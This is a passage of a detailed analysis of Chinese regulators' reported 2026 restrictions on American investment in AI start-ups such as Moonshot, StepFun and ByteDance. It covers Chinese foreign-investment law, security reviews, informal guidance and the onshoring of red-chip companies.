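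Manus's own history suggests a connection. Benchmark's group held at most 15% of the company, but its investment put an American investor on the board and brought questions from the US Treasury. Within about three months the company was moving to Singapore. That doesn't prove that Benchmark wanted the move, and the Singaporean company already existed. But venture funds need buyers for their shares, and American technology giants are among the few that can pay billions for a young company. If the investors hold their shares through an offshore company, they can sell the entire business without any shares changing hands on the mainland. A regulator who wants to prevent such a sale might well prefer to step in years earlier, at the funding round, while the company is still in China and can be given orders. Trivium China also saw the Manus order as a message to American investors to stay away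 from Chinese AI companies.

This reasoning fits young companies such as Moonshot and StepFun, but it fits ByteDance poorly. An American takeover of the whole of ByteDance is hardly realistic, and when one American fund sells ByteDance shares to another, the American stake stays the same size. Bloomberg's sources also described a broader aim of keeping American investors from taking stakes in sectors where national security is a priority. That aim would cover ByteDance, and it would make sense even if no other founder copied Manus. The Manus sale most likely prompted officials to act on a wider worry about American ownership. This is an inference from unnamed sources, and the NDRC's denial in May means that there is no official account of the motive.

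## What regulators reportedly told AI companies in April 2026

Nearly everything known about the April instructions comes from one Bloomberg article published on 24 April. Its sources were anonymous, and some of its claims had more support than others.

| Claim | Source Bloomberg gave |
|---|---|
| In the preceding weeks, agencies including the NDRC told several private firms to refuse US-origin capital in funding rounds unless it had explicit approval | "People familiar with the matter" |
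| Moonshot received this guidance from the NDRC | One person |
| StepFun received similar instructions | Another person |
| Regulators decided on similar restrictions for ByteDance | "The people" |
| Regulators do not want ByteDance to approve secondary share sales to American investors without government consent | One of the people |
| The aim is to keep American investors from taking stakes in sectors that matter for national security | "The people" |
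| The restrictions stem from the Manus sale | None given, though presumably the same people |

Bloomberg cited one person about Moonshot and another about StepFun, so it had at least two sources. It did not say whether they worked for regulators, companies or investors, or whether any of them had seen the guidance in writing. The detail about ByteDance's secondary sales, one of the most specific in the article, came from a single person.

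The NDRC and MOFCOM did not answer faxed requests for comment. Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance did not respond either.

The article is slightly ambiguous about how far the restriction had progressed. Its first sentence describes a plan to restrict technology firms, while its second says that agencies had already given some of them instructions. Regulators had probably started with a few companies and planned to add others, including ByteDance. But some readers understood the restriction as only a proposal. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*, published the same day, discusses what would happen if China implemented the requirement.

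### The correction about ByteDance

Reuters summarised the article that day and noted that it could not immediately verify it. It first reported that regulators had told ByteDance not to allow secondary sales to Americans without clearance. The corrected version, by Sultan and Lamba, says that regulators had "decided on" restrictions for ByteDance, which matches Bloomberg's wording. Reuters states in a note at the top that "told" was wrong.

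Moonshot and StepFun reportedly knew what regulators wanted and could act on it. But if regulators had made a decision about ByteDance and not yet told the company, it could have kept approving sales to Americans in good faith.

Others repeated the mistake anyway. Quartz wrote that regulators had "separately told" ByteDance about secondary sales. More than three weeks after the correction, Lazarus listed ByteDance with Moonshot and StepFun as companies that the NDRC had instructed to refuse American money in funding rounds. That added a second error, because Bloomberg's only detail about ByteDance concerned existing shares. *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), a note by the law firm Withers, also listed ByteDance and Moonshot as companies that would need approval before accepting any American capital.

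### The lack of independent confirmation

The story looked better supported than it was because several publications repeated it. Reuters, Quartz and The Next Web all credited Bloomberg, Withers referred only to "news reports", and Lazarus gave no source. No news organisation other than Bloomberg seems to have confirmed the instructions through its own sources, not even the Financial Times, which had reported several parts of the Manus investigation.

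The Information came closest to confirming the April instructions. In the week of the Manus order, it cited people with direct knowledge who said that Moonshot and DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company, were considering incorporating in China instead of abroad. The securities regulator had signalled that it was less likely to approve listings by Chinese companies incorporated overseas. This is separate evidence that Moonshot was under pressure over its foreign ties that spring, but it does not confirm the instructions, since it concerns a different regulator and a policy that would affect foreign investors of every nationality.

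A month later the Chinese business magazine Caixin ran a long cover story by Gu, Guan and colleagues, *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*. It covers the funding rounds of Moonshot and StepFun without mentioning any limit on American money, but it cites several market participants as saying that DeepSeek's round was closed to foreign investors.

Caixin's silence is weak evidence against Bloomberg's account, because a magazine published in mainland China might well avoid a subject that regulators had kept private. Three days earlier, the NDRC had also publicly denied requiring companies to refuse foreign investment, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*.

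### Which companies and which shares

Bloomberg wrote that "several" firms had received the guidance but named only two. Gu and colleagues count five leading Chinese start-ups that build large models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong in January, and DeepSeek had refused outside money for years. Only Moonshot and StepFun were private and regularly raised money from outside investors, so they were the obvious companies to start with if regulators wanted to stop American money from entering the leading model developers.

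The other firms could be in different industries, since the reported aim refers to sensitive sectors, which could include chips or robotics as well as AI. The Next Web named Zhipu and MiniMax among the companies that might be affected, but Bloomberg did not say that either had received instructions.

The reports are also incomplete about the kinds of shares involved:

| Company | New shares | Existing shares |
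|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and StepFun | Refuse US-origin capital unless the government approves | Nothing reported |
| ByteDance | "Similar" restrictions, with no details | Do not approve sales to American investors without government consent |

If a Moonshot employee sold shares to an American fund, Moonshot would receive no money, so it would not be accepting American capital in any ordinary sense. But the fund would own a stake in Moonshot, which regulators reportedly wanted to prevent. A cautious company would probably ask its regulator before such a sale.

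Nothing in the reports suggests that American shareholders must sell their existing stakes or that they cannot sell to non-American buyers. If American buyers need approval, however, sellers will have fewer bidders and may have to accept a lower price.

The authorities have not published a definition of US-origin capital, a minimum amount, a deadline, an application procedure or a penalty, and Bloomberg's sources described none of these. Companies were reportedly told to refuse the money unless officials approved it, but it isn't clear whether a company may apply for approval. It could be that officials decide for themselves when to make an exception.

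### Four invented cases

For example, a Californian venture fund with only American investors that put $50 million into Moonshot at a valuation of $18 billion would own less than 0.3% of the company. The instructions as reported clearly cover this purchase, and no known threshold exempts it for being small. It is unclear who would ask for approval, which agency would decide, and on what grounds.

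How long approval takes could matter as much as whether it is granted. Wang Jie, an investor in Moonshot, told Gu and colleagues that many companies were running three funding rounds at once, at valuations that could differ threefold. Moonshot raised its asking price from $17 billion to $18 billion within half a month. If approval took three months, other investors would probably have filled the round by then. China's published security review at least gives officials a timetable, starting with 15 working days to decide whether a deal needs review, as Withers notes.

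The fund might try to avoid the delay by lending Moonshot the $50 million, with the loan converting into shares only if regulators consent. Morgan Lewis suggested convertible instruments with regulatory conditions as one lower-risk way to invest in Chinese AI companies. But American money would still reach Moonshot immediately, even though the fund would hold no shares. Nobody has said whether the April instructions cover loans.

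The second case is a $400 million fund that is registered in Singapore and run by a Singaporean firm, but American endowments supplied $240 million of its money as limited partners. Asian investors supplied the rest. The fund wants to invest $20 million in StepFun. Because 60% of the fund's money is American, $12 million of that investment would come from the United States.

Bloomberg's phrase "capital of US origin" suggests that regulators look at where the money comes from. If so, the fund might need approval for the whole $20 million, or only if the American share exceeded some limit. But the reported aim is to keep American investors from taking stakes, and the endowments would have no direct stake in StepFun and probably no contact with it, so the fund might not need approval. StepFun might not know that some of the money is American, since venture funds often keep their limited partners'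 names confidential.

The American outbound rule, by contrast, has written exemptions for limited partners. Some fund managers go further than those exemptions require and keep American money in a separate fund. Bloomberg Law's *China Venture Capital Boosting Parallel Funds for US Investors* (2026) reports that at least two China-based managers had recently used such "parallel" funds, including ZhenFund, an early backer of Manus.

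Parallel funds were a response to American law, but the Singaporean firm could use one to keep American money out of StepFun. The whole $20 million would then have to come from the $160 million of Asian money. The investment would make up 12.5% of the Asian fund, compared with 5% of the combined fund, so the Asian investors would bear a more concentrated risk. This might still not satisfy regulators if they also cared about other American ties, such as an American citizen among the managers.

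In the third case, an American fund already owns 2% of a Chinese AI company, which is about to issue new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company. If the fund buys none, its stake will shrink to 1.8%. To stay at 2%, it must buy 2% of the new shares, which would cost $20 million if the company were worth $10 billion after the round. Venture investors often have a contractual right to buy these shares.

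The $20 million is American money in a funding round, so the company should refuse it if the reported wording is accurate. But the fund would own the same percentage as before, which weakens the security argument for refusing. No report mentions an exemption for existing shareholders. Without one, the company might have to choose between breaking a contract and disregarding its regulator.

The last case is an American who buys StepFun shares on the Hong Kong exchange after the company lists there. (Bloomberg reported that StepFun was considering a $500 million listing at the time.) The instructions as reported depend on the company turning investors away. StepFun couldn't do that here, because the American would buy from an existing shareholder through a broker. Bloomberg reported no limits on trading in Zhipu or MiniMax, which were already on the exchange.

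Buying shares in the initial offering would be different for the American, because it looks much more like a funding round. Those shares can be new, in which case the money goes to the company, and in Hong Kong the company and its banks often line up large "cornerstone" investors in advance. It is unclear from the reports whether the instructions would apply. Zhou points out that even after a company lists, China's published security review measures can apply to shares that foreigners buy on a stock exchange, if the purchase affects national security. Reviewers are unlikely to be interested in an ordinary investor with a few thousand shares.

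### First reactions

Investors had little time to react to the April instructions before the Manus order came on the next working day. Most of the investors and founders quoted in the press that week were talking about the order.

Responding to the Bloomberg report, The Next Web called the approval requirement the inbound counterpart to the American rule on outbound investment. It linked the requirement to an announcement that week by the Trump administration, which said it would crack down on Chinese companies that use American models to train their own, a practice called distillation. The Next Web described the two moves as an escalation within 24 hours. But Bloomberg's sources said that regulators had been speaking to companies for weeks, so the guidance can't have been a reply to that announcement.

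Lazarus called the requirement a "permission slip" with roughly the same effect as a ban. That may turn out to be right, particularly if approvals take longer than funding rounds, but it depends on how often officials grant them. Lazarus gives no example of a company that had asked for approval.

The law firm Withers advised foreign funds to check a company's corporate structure early for connections to China, and to review their contracts for possible obstacles and delays. Another firm, Morgan Lewis, writing about the Manus order, warned minority investors that government action could reduce the value of their shares or block a sale, and that, unlike an acquirer, they would usually lack the control rights to do much about it.

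Some American investors had already lost interest. Linus Liang of Kyber Knight, a San Francisco venture firm, said the firm had been cautious about cross-border deals before the Manus order, according to The New York Times' *The Split Between China and Silicon Valley Just Got Wider* (2026).

A founder in China who had raised money abroad, but not in the United States, told The New York Times that it was not worth trying to persuade Silicon Valley investors that a business could be separated from China. Most founders were raising money at home, the founder said. Others were turning to investors in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Australia. A restriction on American money alone would still let those investors take part, unless they had American limited partners.

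Homan Yuen, an investor at the Californian firm Keymaker VC, thought a wider split could strengthen Chinese technology over time, because founders would keep building companies instead of selling them. Graham Webster, a Stanford academic, expected it to hold entrepreneurs back if they could not sell to the companies that wanted to buy. Both were discussing takeovers, so their arguments apply only indirectly to a fund that wants a small stake. Semafor's *China tech startups feel chilling effect after Beijing blocks Manus sale* (2026) reported that one billionaire founder was already strictly separating Chinese and American operations.

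Jerry Bai, founding partner of the venture firm Glory Ventures, told Gu and colleagues in May that limited partners who invest in dollars had recently begun to look at China again. Some of these investors may not be American. He also said that renminbi limited partners were more plentiful than at any time in the past five years. A sought-after AI company that was unsure whether an offer counted as US-origin capital could therefore probably turn it down and still raise money elsewhere.

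## The official denial of May 2026 and what Chinese law allows

At a press conference on 22 May 2026, four weeks after Bloomberg's report, a journalist asked the NDRC whether Beijing planned to ask Chinese firms to refuse American capital. "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment," replied Li Chao, the commission's spokesperson, according to Reuters. Li added that foreign investment must comply with Chinese law and must not harm China's national security or interests.

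State media reported a little more of the answer. Xinhua's *NDRC* (2026) reports Li as saying that China would continue to implement its Foreign Investment Law and properly manage risks. Zhang's *China backs tech firms' deeper integration into global networks* (2026) adds that the NDRC promised to strengthen "risk prevention and control". Li did not mention American money, government approval or any company by name in any of these accounts.

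### Two readings of the denial

| | Bloomberg's sources, April | Li Chao, May |
|---|---|---|
| What officials did | "Told" companies to refuse money | Never "required" companies to refuse it |
| Which companies | Several private firms, including Moonshot and StepFun | Chinese technology companies in general |
| Whose money | US-origin capital | Foreign investment |
| Exceptions | Money that the government approves | None mentioned |

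Li's statement and Bloomberg's report can both be literally true. If a company must ask the government before taking American money but can freely take money from Singapore or Abu Dhabi, nobody has required it to refuse foreign investment. Li could have contradicted Bloomberg much more directly by saying that companies may accept American money without asking anyone, or that the NDRC had given Moonshot no instructions. The national security condition also leaves officials room to object to particular investors.

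But Bloomberg's sources may have overstated the matter. Perhaps officials asked a few companies to consult them before taking American money, or warned them about particular funds, and somebody described this to Bloomberg as an instruction to refuse. Bloomberg's report still seems to lack independent confirmation. The general wording of Li's reply isn't suspicious in itself, since government spokespeople often answer specific questions with statements of broad policy. The question was about American capital, so reporters naturally took the reply to cover it. Deng wrote that the NDRC had denied pressuring companies, and MLex's headline, *China denies plans to restrict US investment in AI startups* (2026), goes further.

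The wording doesn't support a firm distinction between "told" and "required", because the usual Chinese verb for "require", *yaoqiu*, can also mean "ask", and the contrast may exist only in English.

The denial is good evidence against a general ban on foreign money, but Bloomberg had not reported one. It is weaker evidence against an approval requirement for American money, because Li never mentioned approval and the NDRC had reason to play the matter down. The Manus order had alarmed foreign businesses, which the commission was trying to attract. In September it told representatives of more than 60 American companies that they were welcome to expand in China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. companies welcome to expand in China* (2026). Those companies already operated in China, in fields from agriculture to advanced technology, and Xinhua's account does not mention venture capital. Regulators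 probably did say something to AI companies about American money, but the denial makes it less certain that they set a firm approval requirement.

### The Foreign Investment Law and the negative list

Li's condition closely follows Article 6 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Foreign Investment* (2019), which took effect in January 2020. That article requires foreign investors to obey Chinese law and not to endanger national security or harm the public interest. The law's general principle is that foreign investors should get terms no worse than Chinese investors get, except in industries on a published "negative list", where the government bans foreign investment or sets conditions on it.

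The NDRC and MOFCOM issued the current edition, *Special Administrative Measures (Negative List) for Foreign Investment Access (2024 Edition)*, in September 2024, and it removed the last restrictions on manufacturing. The official Chinese text has 29 items, and none of them names AI. As far as the list is concerned, an American fund could own the whole of a company that only develops language models. Offering services to the public over the internet is different, because two of the items may then apply:

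- Foreigners may own no more than 50% of a company that provides "value-added" telecommunications, a category that takes in many online services. E-commerce is among the exceptions.
- Foreigners may not invest in internet news, online publishing, online video and audio programmes, most online cultural businesses, or services that publish information to the public. The ban excludes whatever China agreed to open when it joined the World Trade Organization.

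A chatbot company probably needs a telecommunications licence, and it could fall into the banned categories depending on what it publishes. ByteDance falls into those categories much more clearly, since it runs video and news apps in China. Companies in this position have used the VIE structure. The list does not mention VIE contracts, so it neither approves nor forbids them.

The list's notes, given in English in Beijing Municipal Government's *Special Administrative Measures (Negative List) for Foreign Investment Access (2024 Edition) Notes* (2024), require officials to refuse licences and company registrations to foreign investors who do not meet the conditions. China's cabinet, the State Council, can exempt a particular investment. Nothing in the list or the notes treats Americans differently from other foreigners. Published policy was moving towards fewer restrictions. In March 2026,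 the month before Bloomberg's report, the NDRC said it would shorten the list further by 2030 and open up more of the internet and telecommunications sectors, according to MLex's *China to further cut foreign investment negative list in 2026-2030 plan* (2026).

Article 40 of the Foreign Investment Law would have given Beijing a legal basis for publishing a rule against American capital. It lets China take "appropriate measures" against a country that applies discriminatory investment restrictions to it, and the US outbound rule, which was written with China in mind, is an obvious candidate. No report mentions the NDRC citing Article 40. The timing of a published rule would also have been awkward. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* noted that in late April the two governments were reportedly negotiating over investment in each other's economies and preparing for a possible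 visit by President Trump.

An unpublished restriction fits the law less well. Article 10 requires the authorities to publish normative documents on foreign investment, meaning official documents that set general rules. Article 24 bars these documents from imposing conditions on market access without a basis in laws or administrative regulations. But if officials only speak to two or three companies, there may be no document, and these safeguards would be hard to apply.

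An American fund that a company had turned away would also struggle to complain. Article 26 lets foreign-invested enterprises and their investors challenge official actions through a complaints office or in court. But the fund isn't yet an investor in the company, and the company's managers were the ones who refused its investment. The fund might not know that an official was involved.

### The security review

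China can also stop an investment on national security grounds, even in an industry that the negative list leaves open. The *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), issued by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Commerce, set out the procedure and have been in force since January 2021. The two agencies jointly lead the review office, which sits inside the NDRC and ordered Meta and Manus to undo their deal.

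The investor or the Chinese company must declare an investment in advance, whatever the size of the stake, if the company works in the arms industry or supplies it, or if the investment is close to a military site. One of them must also declare in advance any investment that gives a foreigner "actual control" of a company in an important field that bears on national security. The listed fields include energy, transport and finance, as well as "important information technology and Internet products and services" and "key technologies". The measures do not define these terms or name AI, but a leading developer of language models could plausibly fall under both.

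A foreign investor has actual control if any of the following is true:

- It owns at least half of the company. (Some English versions have "more than 50%", but the Chinese wording includes exactly half.)
- It owns less than half, but its votes give it major influence over decisions of the board or the shareholders.
- It has major influence over the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology in some other way.

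After a declaration, the office has 15 working days to decide whether the deal needs a review. If it does, a general review takes up to 30 working days. Deals that still raise concerns go to a special review of up to 60 more working days, which ends in clearance, clearance with conditions, or a ban. The whole process can take 105 working days, or about five months, and the parties are not allowed to complete the investment in the meantime. It can take longer because the time limit is paused while the parties supply extra documents and restarts if they change their plan. The office can also extend a special review, and the measures set no limit on the extension, as Pekingnology's *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security review Rules* (2020) points out.

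If an investor skips a compulsory declaration, the office first orders it to file one. If the investor still refuses, the office can order it to sell the shares and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The measures don't impose a fine. Violations also go into a national credit database and may lead to penalties from several government departments at once, according to the Chinese law firm CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*. Under the Foreign Investment Law, lawful review decisions are final.

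Investors who are unsure may consult the office before declaring anything. But they cannot get a formal or informal opinion from it, according to the law firm Dechert's guide, *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

### A 3% stake in an offshore company

Suppose an American fund pays $300 million for new shares in the Cayman Islands holding company of a Beijing AI developer. The holding company is worth $10 billion after the round, so the fund owns 3% of it. The developer does no military work.

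The measures probably apply to the purchase even though no shares change hands in mainland China. They cover investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" in China, and the Cayman company will pass the money to its mainland subsidiary. The argument for Chinese jurisdiction is stronger than it was with Manus, because the staff and the business are still in Beijing. Morgan Lewis concluded from the Manus order that offshore restructuring no longer protects technology of Chinese origin from Chinese regulators.

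The control requirement is a much bigger obstacle to a formal review. With 3% of the votes, the fund cannot pass a shareholder resolution and can rarely block one. If it has no other rights, it does not have actual control and does not have to declare the investment.

Venture investors usually negotiate for more than that. The fund might ask for a seat on the board and a veto over the annual budget, new share issues or a sale of the company. One seat out of seven would probably not give it control, but a veto over the budget could count as major influence over the company's finances. The measures do not define "major" or specify whether officials should add together the stakes of separate foreign investors. Ten such funds would together own 30% of the company, and each could argue that it had no control.

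The office can demand a declaration only for deals that the parties should have declared in the first place. In Pekingnology's English version, the office may demand declarations for investments "outside" the compulsory categories, which would include the 3% stake. But the Chinese text that Pekingnology prints beside it has "within", as does the English text in UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*.

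The office might still review very small stakes under Article 2, which covers any foreign investment that may affect national security. But when the NDRC and MOFCOM issued the measures, they promised to review investments with precision and avoid stretching the concept of security too far. A review of a 3% stake with no special rights would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

Informal guidance avoids these difficulties. An official can tell the company not to sell the shares, whatever the size of the stake and wherever the holding company is registered, because the managers live and work in China. The official can also single out American money, which the measures do not. Giving up its board seat and vetoes would make the fund safer from a formal review, but might not satisfy the April instructions, which reportedly depend on where the money comes from. The gap in the formal rules is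 a plausible reason for regulators to have used window guidance, although no official has given that explanation.

### How informal guidance binds a company

No statute requires a company to follow window guidance, but officials will make later decisions that affect the company, which puts pressure on it to comply. For an AI start-up, the most important of these may concern its stock market listing. Chinese companies that want to list abroad or in Hong Kong must file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), and some must also pass a security review, as Dechert explains. Moonshot and StepFun were considering listings when Bloomberg published its report. Although the CSRC is separate from the NDRC, a company can't assume that it will ignore the NDRC's objections.

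Even a small risk of retaliation can outweigh the benefit of an American offer. In an invented example, an American fund offers a company $50 million for shares that the next bidder would buy for $48 million, so the company gains $2 million by accepting the American offer. If missing its planned listing would lose the company $200 million, a rise of one percentage point in the chance of missing it cancels that gain. A company with plenty of willing Chinese investors would probably refuse the American money, even if it doubted that the regulator would retaliate.

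Licences work in a similar way. An internet company needs them to operate, and an official who wants to show disapproval can delay an application without rejecting it. Even a few months' delay sets a company back when its competitors keep releasing better models.

Officials can also pressure founders personally. Press reports disagreed about whether the founders of Manus were under a formal exit ban or had only been advised to stay in China. The distinction may not matter much to a founder who runs an international business, because ignoring the advice could lead to a formal ban that the founder would discover only when trying to leave.

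The ride-hailing company Didi is a well-known example of what can happen to a company that ignores informal advice. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2021 China's internet regulator suggested Didi delay its New York listing and examine its data security first, but did not order it to wait. Didi listed at the end of June. Within days the regulator opened a cybersecurity review and told app stores to remove Didi's app. In 2022 Didi left the New York exchange, and the regulator fined it about $1.2 billion. The official grounds for the fine were breaches of data and network security laws, so nobody can prove that Didi was punished for ignoring the advice, but other companies could still see the risk of ignoring a suggestion. The regulator could also have said truthfully that it never required Didi to delay.

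Window guidance lets officials act within days, restrict two companies without alarming the rest of the industry, and drop the policy quietly if it does harm. A published rule would take longer, and a foreign government could more easily retaliate against it.

This flexibility leaves companies and investors uncertain about what is allowed. A lawyer can read the security review measures and advise a fund that a 3% stake without vetoes probably needs no declaration, but nobody can give such advice about the April instructions. A company that does not know whether HongShan's money counts as American may refuse it to be safe, so the guidance can keep out more capital than officials intended. Different officials may also tell two companies different things, and the companies have no text to settle which is right.

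Formal procedures in China can be opaque too. The Manus order gave no reasons. The State Council adopted its new regulations on Chinese investment abroad on 17 April 2026 but did not publish them until 1 June, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). A founder who took a call from a regulator in May could not have known whether the official was describing a forthcoming rule or expressing a personal opinion.

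## Moving company ownership back to mainland China

A separate limit on "red chips" became public in March 2026, a month before Bloomberg reported the April instructions. A red chip is a company incorporated abroad whose business and assets are mainly in mainland China. Moonshot and StepFun were both red chips and wanted to list in Hong Kong. To do so, they now had to restructure so that investors owned a mainland company instead of a foreign one, a change known as onshoring.

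### The limit on red-chip listings

Regulators had been discouraging red chips from applying to list in Hong Kong and had asked some to restructure first, but had not banned them from applying, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026). The securities regulator, the CSRC, then confirmed that it had guided some companies to unwind their structures, as Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026) reports. The evidence for this limit is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the April instructions, which no regulator has acknowledged.

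Accounts of the motive differ. People familiar with the matter told Reuters (carried by Khaleej Times) that the NDRC was worried about weak oversight of how red chips spent the money they raised. Lawyers and bankers quoted in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* thought Beijing might also want to discourage American funds from investing in strategic industries. One lawyer cited Manus as proof that China struggles to regulate a company with headquarters abroad. But a banker said the CSRC made its first requests in 2025, and Meta didn't announce the Manus purchase until 29 December that year. The policy probably began before the sale, which then gave officials another reason to pursue the policy.

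The CSRC still approved some listings by red chips. In June it approved a Hong Kong listing by Momenta, a self-driving company incorporated offshore, according to *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown* (Qi, 2026).

In November, the CSRC told law firms that any red chip established after China's offshore listing rules took effect in March 2023 must move its incorporation to China before listing outside the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026). Previously, companies could try to persuade the CSRC that they needed the structure, though most failed. The guidance was confidential, and the CSRC did not immediately comment on it. Moonshot and StepFun were both founded in 2023, so neither could be sure of being exempt, but ByteDance presumably was because it was founded in 2012.

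By 21 November 2026 the CSRC had approved Hong Kong listings for only six red chips that year, compared with 50 in 2025, according to data from law firms and Reuters published by AsiaOne. The real fall is probably smaller, from 29 to six, or almost 80%. Figures from the law firm Han Kun, reproduced by ION Analytics, show 29 such listings in Hong Kong in 2025, and the total reaches 50 only if listings in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan are included.

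### How onshoring works

The order varies, but a company with an offshore parent and VIE contracts usually has to do the following:

1. The founders choose a mainland company as the new parent. It is often the operating company, which already has the licences.
2. Investors leave the Cayman company. They either exchange their shares for shares in the mainland parent, or sell them back to the Cayman company and reinvest on the mainland.
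3. The group ends the contracts that gave the offshore company control, and the new parent takes over the mainland subsidiary.
4. The investors and the offshore companies pay any Chinese tax due on their gains.
5. The mainland company registers its foreign shareholders.
6. The parent becomes a joint-stock company, the legal form it needs for a listing, and applies to the CSRC and the Hong Kong exchange. The founders can then close the offshore companies.

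Mainland registration makes foreign ownership easier for officials to see. *監管概覽*, the regulatory chapter of a draft prospectus from a company applying to list in Hong Kong, explains that when a foreigner buys into a wholly Chinese company, a report must be filed through the national company registration system, and another after each later change. A Cayman company's list of shareholders is not normally public.

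Buying out the investors can be difficult because a company worth $10 billion does not have $10 billion in cash. It can buy back shares in stages, using money invested in the mainland company to pay for the next purchase. It can also set a price far below market value, but the tax office may not accept it. Investors from different funding rounds also have different rights and plans for selling, which makes it hard to find terms that suit them all.

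In March, bankers expected the process to delay listings by at least six months. Some companies might give up on listing because of the cost, according to Khaleej Times.

### StepFun's restructuring

StepFun was already unwinding its overseas entities in April, which could take months and have significant tax consequences, according to Bloomberg's sources. It also became a joint-stock company that month and raised its registered capital by 135%, 凤凰网科技 reported in June in *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). The increase could reflect offshore investors taking shares in the mainland company, but converting to a joint-stock company can also raise registered capital without new investors.

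According to the same Chinese report, StepFun had dismantled its red-chip structure by 8 June and was preparing to apply for a Hong Kong listing as early as that day. It would list H shares, which are shares in a mainland company that trade in Hong Kong.

AsiaOne's November article is hard to reconcile with this. It describes StepFun as one of the companies that "have been working on" moving their incorporation back to China, and its listing as still planned. Perhaps the mainland company became the parent in the spring while tax and the closure of the offshore entities took longer, or the June report may have been premature. StepFun did not respond to the reporters' request for comment, and it remains unclear from public reports whether it has finished the move.

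### Moonshot's restructuring

Moonshot told shareholders in May that it would begin dismantling its offshore structure. In July it sent them a resolution on a Hong Kong listing, which could take place within six months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026).

By August, Moonshot AI was also bringing in state-backed investors, hoping to win regulators' approval. The offshore entity through which it had raised dollars was one of the problems it might have to solve first, according to *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

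Moonshot filed confidentially for the listing in early September. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* describes the overhaul as already done. But people familiar with the matter said at about the same time that it was unfinished (杨, 2026, *消息称月之暗面考虑港沪两地双重上市*), and later reports support them. In mid-November Moonshot was still planning to close the Cayman company, buy back early investors' shares and have those investors reinvest in its main company in mainland China, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal.

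Investors might keep the option of dollar deals through an entity outside the mainland. It is unclear what form that would take, or whether the CSRC would accept it.

A shareholder dispute was a further complication. Recurrent.ai, an AI software company, and some of its investors have accused Moonshot's chief executive and chief technology officer of wrongdoing and want compensation. AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026) reported in October that the two executives were in talks to settle before the listing. Moonshot has good reason to settle with its shareholders because it needs them to exchange one set of shares for another.

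Moonshot was aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027 and was considering a second listing in Shanghai. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributed the Shanghai plan to the company's need for cash and the long queue in Hong Kong. Another start-up, 01.AI, also plans to list in 2027 after restructuring its offshore holdings, according to *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot* (Chang, 2026).

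### An American fund with a 5% stake

Suppose an American fund paid $50 million for 5% of a Cayman company that is now worth $10 billion. The stake is worth $500 million, a gain of $450 million.

A foreign company with no office in China normally pays 10% Chinese tax on gains from Chinese shares. If an offshore arrangement has no reasonable commercial purpose, the tax authorities can tax the sale of the offshore company as a sale of the Chinese business underneath. The table assumes they do so here and that the company's value stays the same. It excludes American tax.

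| The fund's choice | Cash before tax | Chinese tax now | What the fund has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange its shares, with tax due immediately | None | $45 million | 5% of the mainland company, after finding $45 million elsewhere |
| Exchange its shares, with tax deferred | None | None | 5% of the mainland company, with tax due when it sells |
| Sell at full value and reinvest what is left | $500 million | $45 million | 4.55% of the mainland company |
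| Sell to a Chinese buyer at a 10% discount | $450 million | $40 million | $410 million and no shares |

A tax-deferred exchange is the most attractive option for a fund that wants to stay invested, but cross-border exchanges qualify for deferral only under narrow conditions. If the fund instead sells and reinvests, as Moonshot reportedly wants its early investors to do, it must add $45 million of its own money to keep a 5% stake.

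Reinvestment could also need permission from both governments. The fund would be using American money to buy new shares in a Chinese AI company, which the April instructions reportedly forbid without approval. The US outbound rule lets Americans keep shares they bought before 2025, but the Treasury might treat the reinvestment as a new purchase. If the company had trained a model with enough computing power to trigger a ban, the fund might be able to sell its old shares but not buy the new ones.

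A fund that stays also cannot sell its shares in the mainland company for 12 months after it lists, Kenny How of the Hong Kong Securities & Futures Professional Association told Reuters. If the shares fell by a fifth in that time, the fund would lose $100 million on paper, more than twice the tax bill. The fund's existing shares can trade in Hong Kong only after the company files with the CSRC to convert them into H shares.

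Much of the American stake in Moonshot is probably held indirectly by limited partners in funds such as HongShan's. A manager with both dollar and renminbi funds could sell the dollar fund's stake and buy a similar one through the renminbi fund. The manager's name would stay on the shareholder list, but the American pensions and endowments would no longer have a stake. Because the manager would be acting for both the seller and the buyer, they would depend on it to get them a fair price. Nothing published shows that HongShan has done this with Moonshot.

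### Why the change may last

Onshoring is much harder to undo than refusing American investment. A company that turns down American money this month can accept it next month if officials change their minds, and its existing American shareholders keep their shares in the meantime. Once Moonshot has closed its Cayman company, moving back offshore would require setting up a new one, persuading investors to move again and possibly paying tax a second time. Under the November guidance, the new company could not list outside the mainland.

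The CSRC also has more formal power here than regulators had in April. Since March 2023, red chips have needed its approval to list abroad or in Hong Kong, and it can withhold that approval. The listing limit affects all foreign shareholders. Dollar funds typically invest in companies incorporated offshore, so some may avoid start-ups that begin with a mainland parent.

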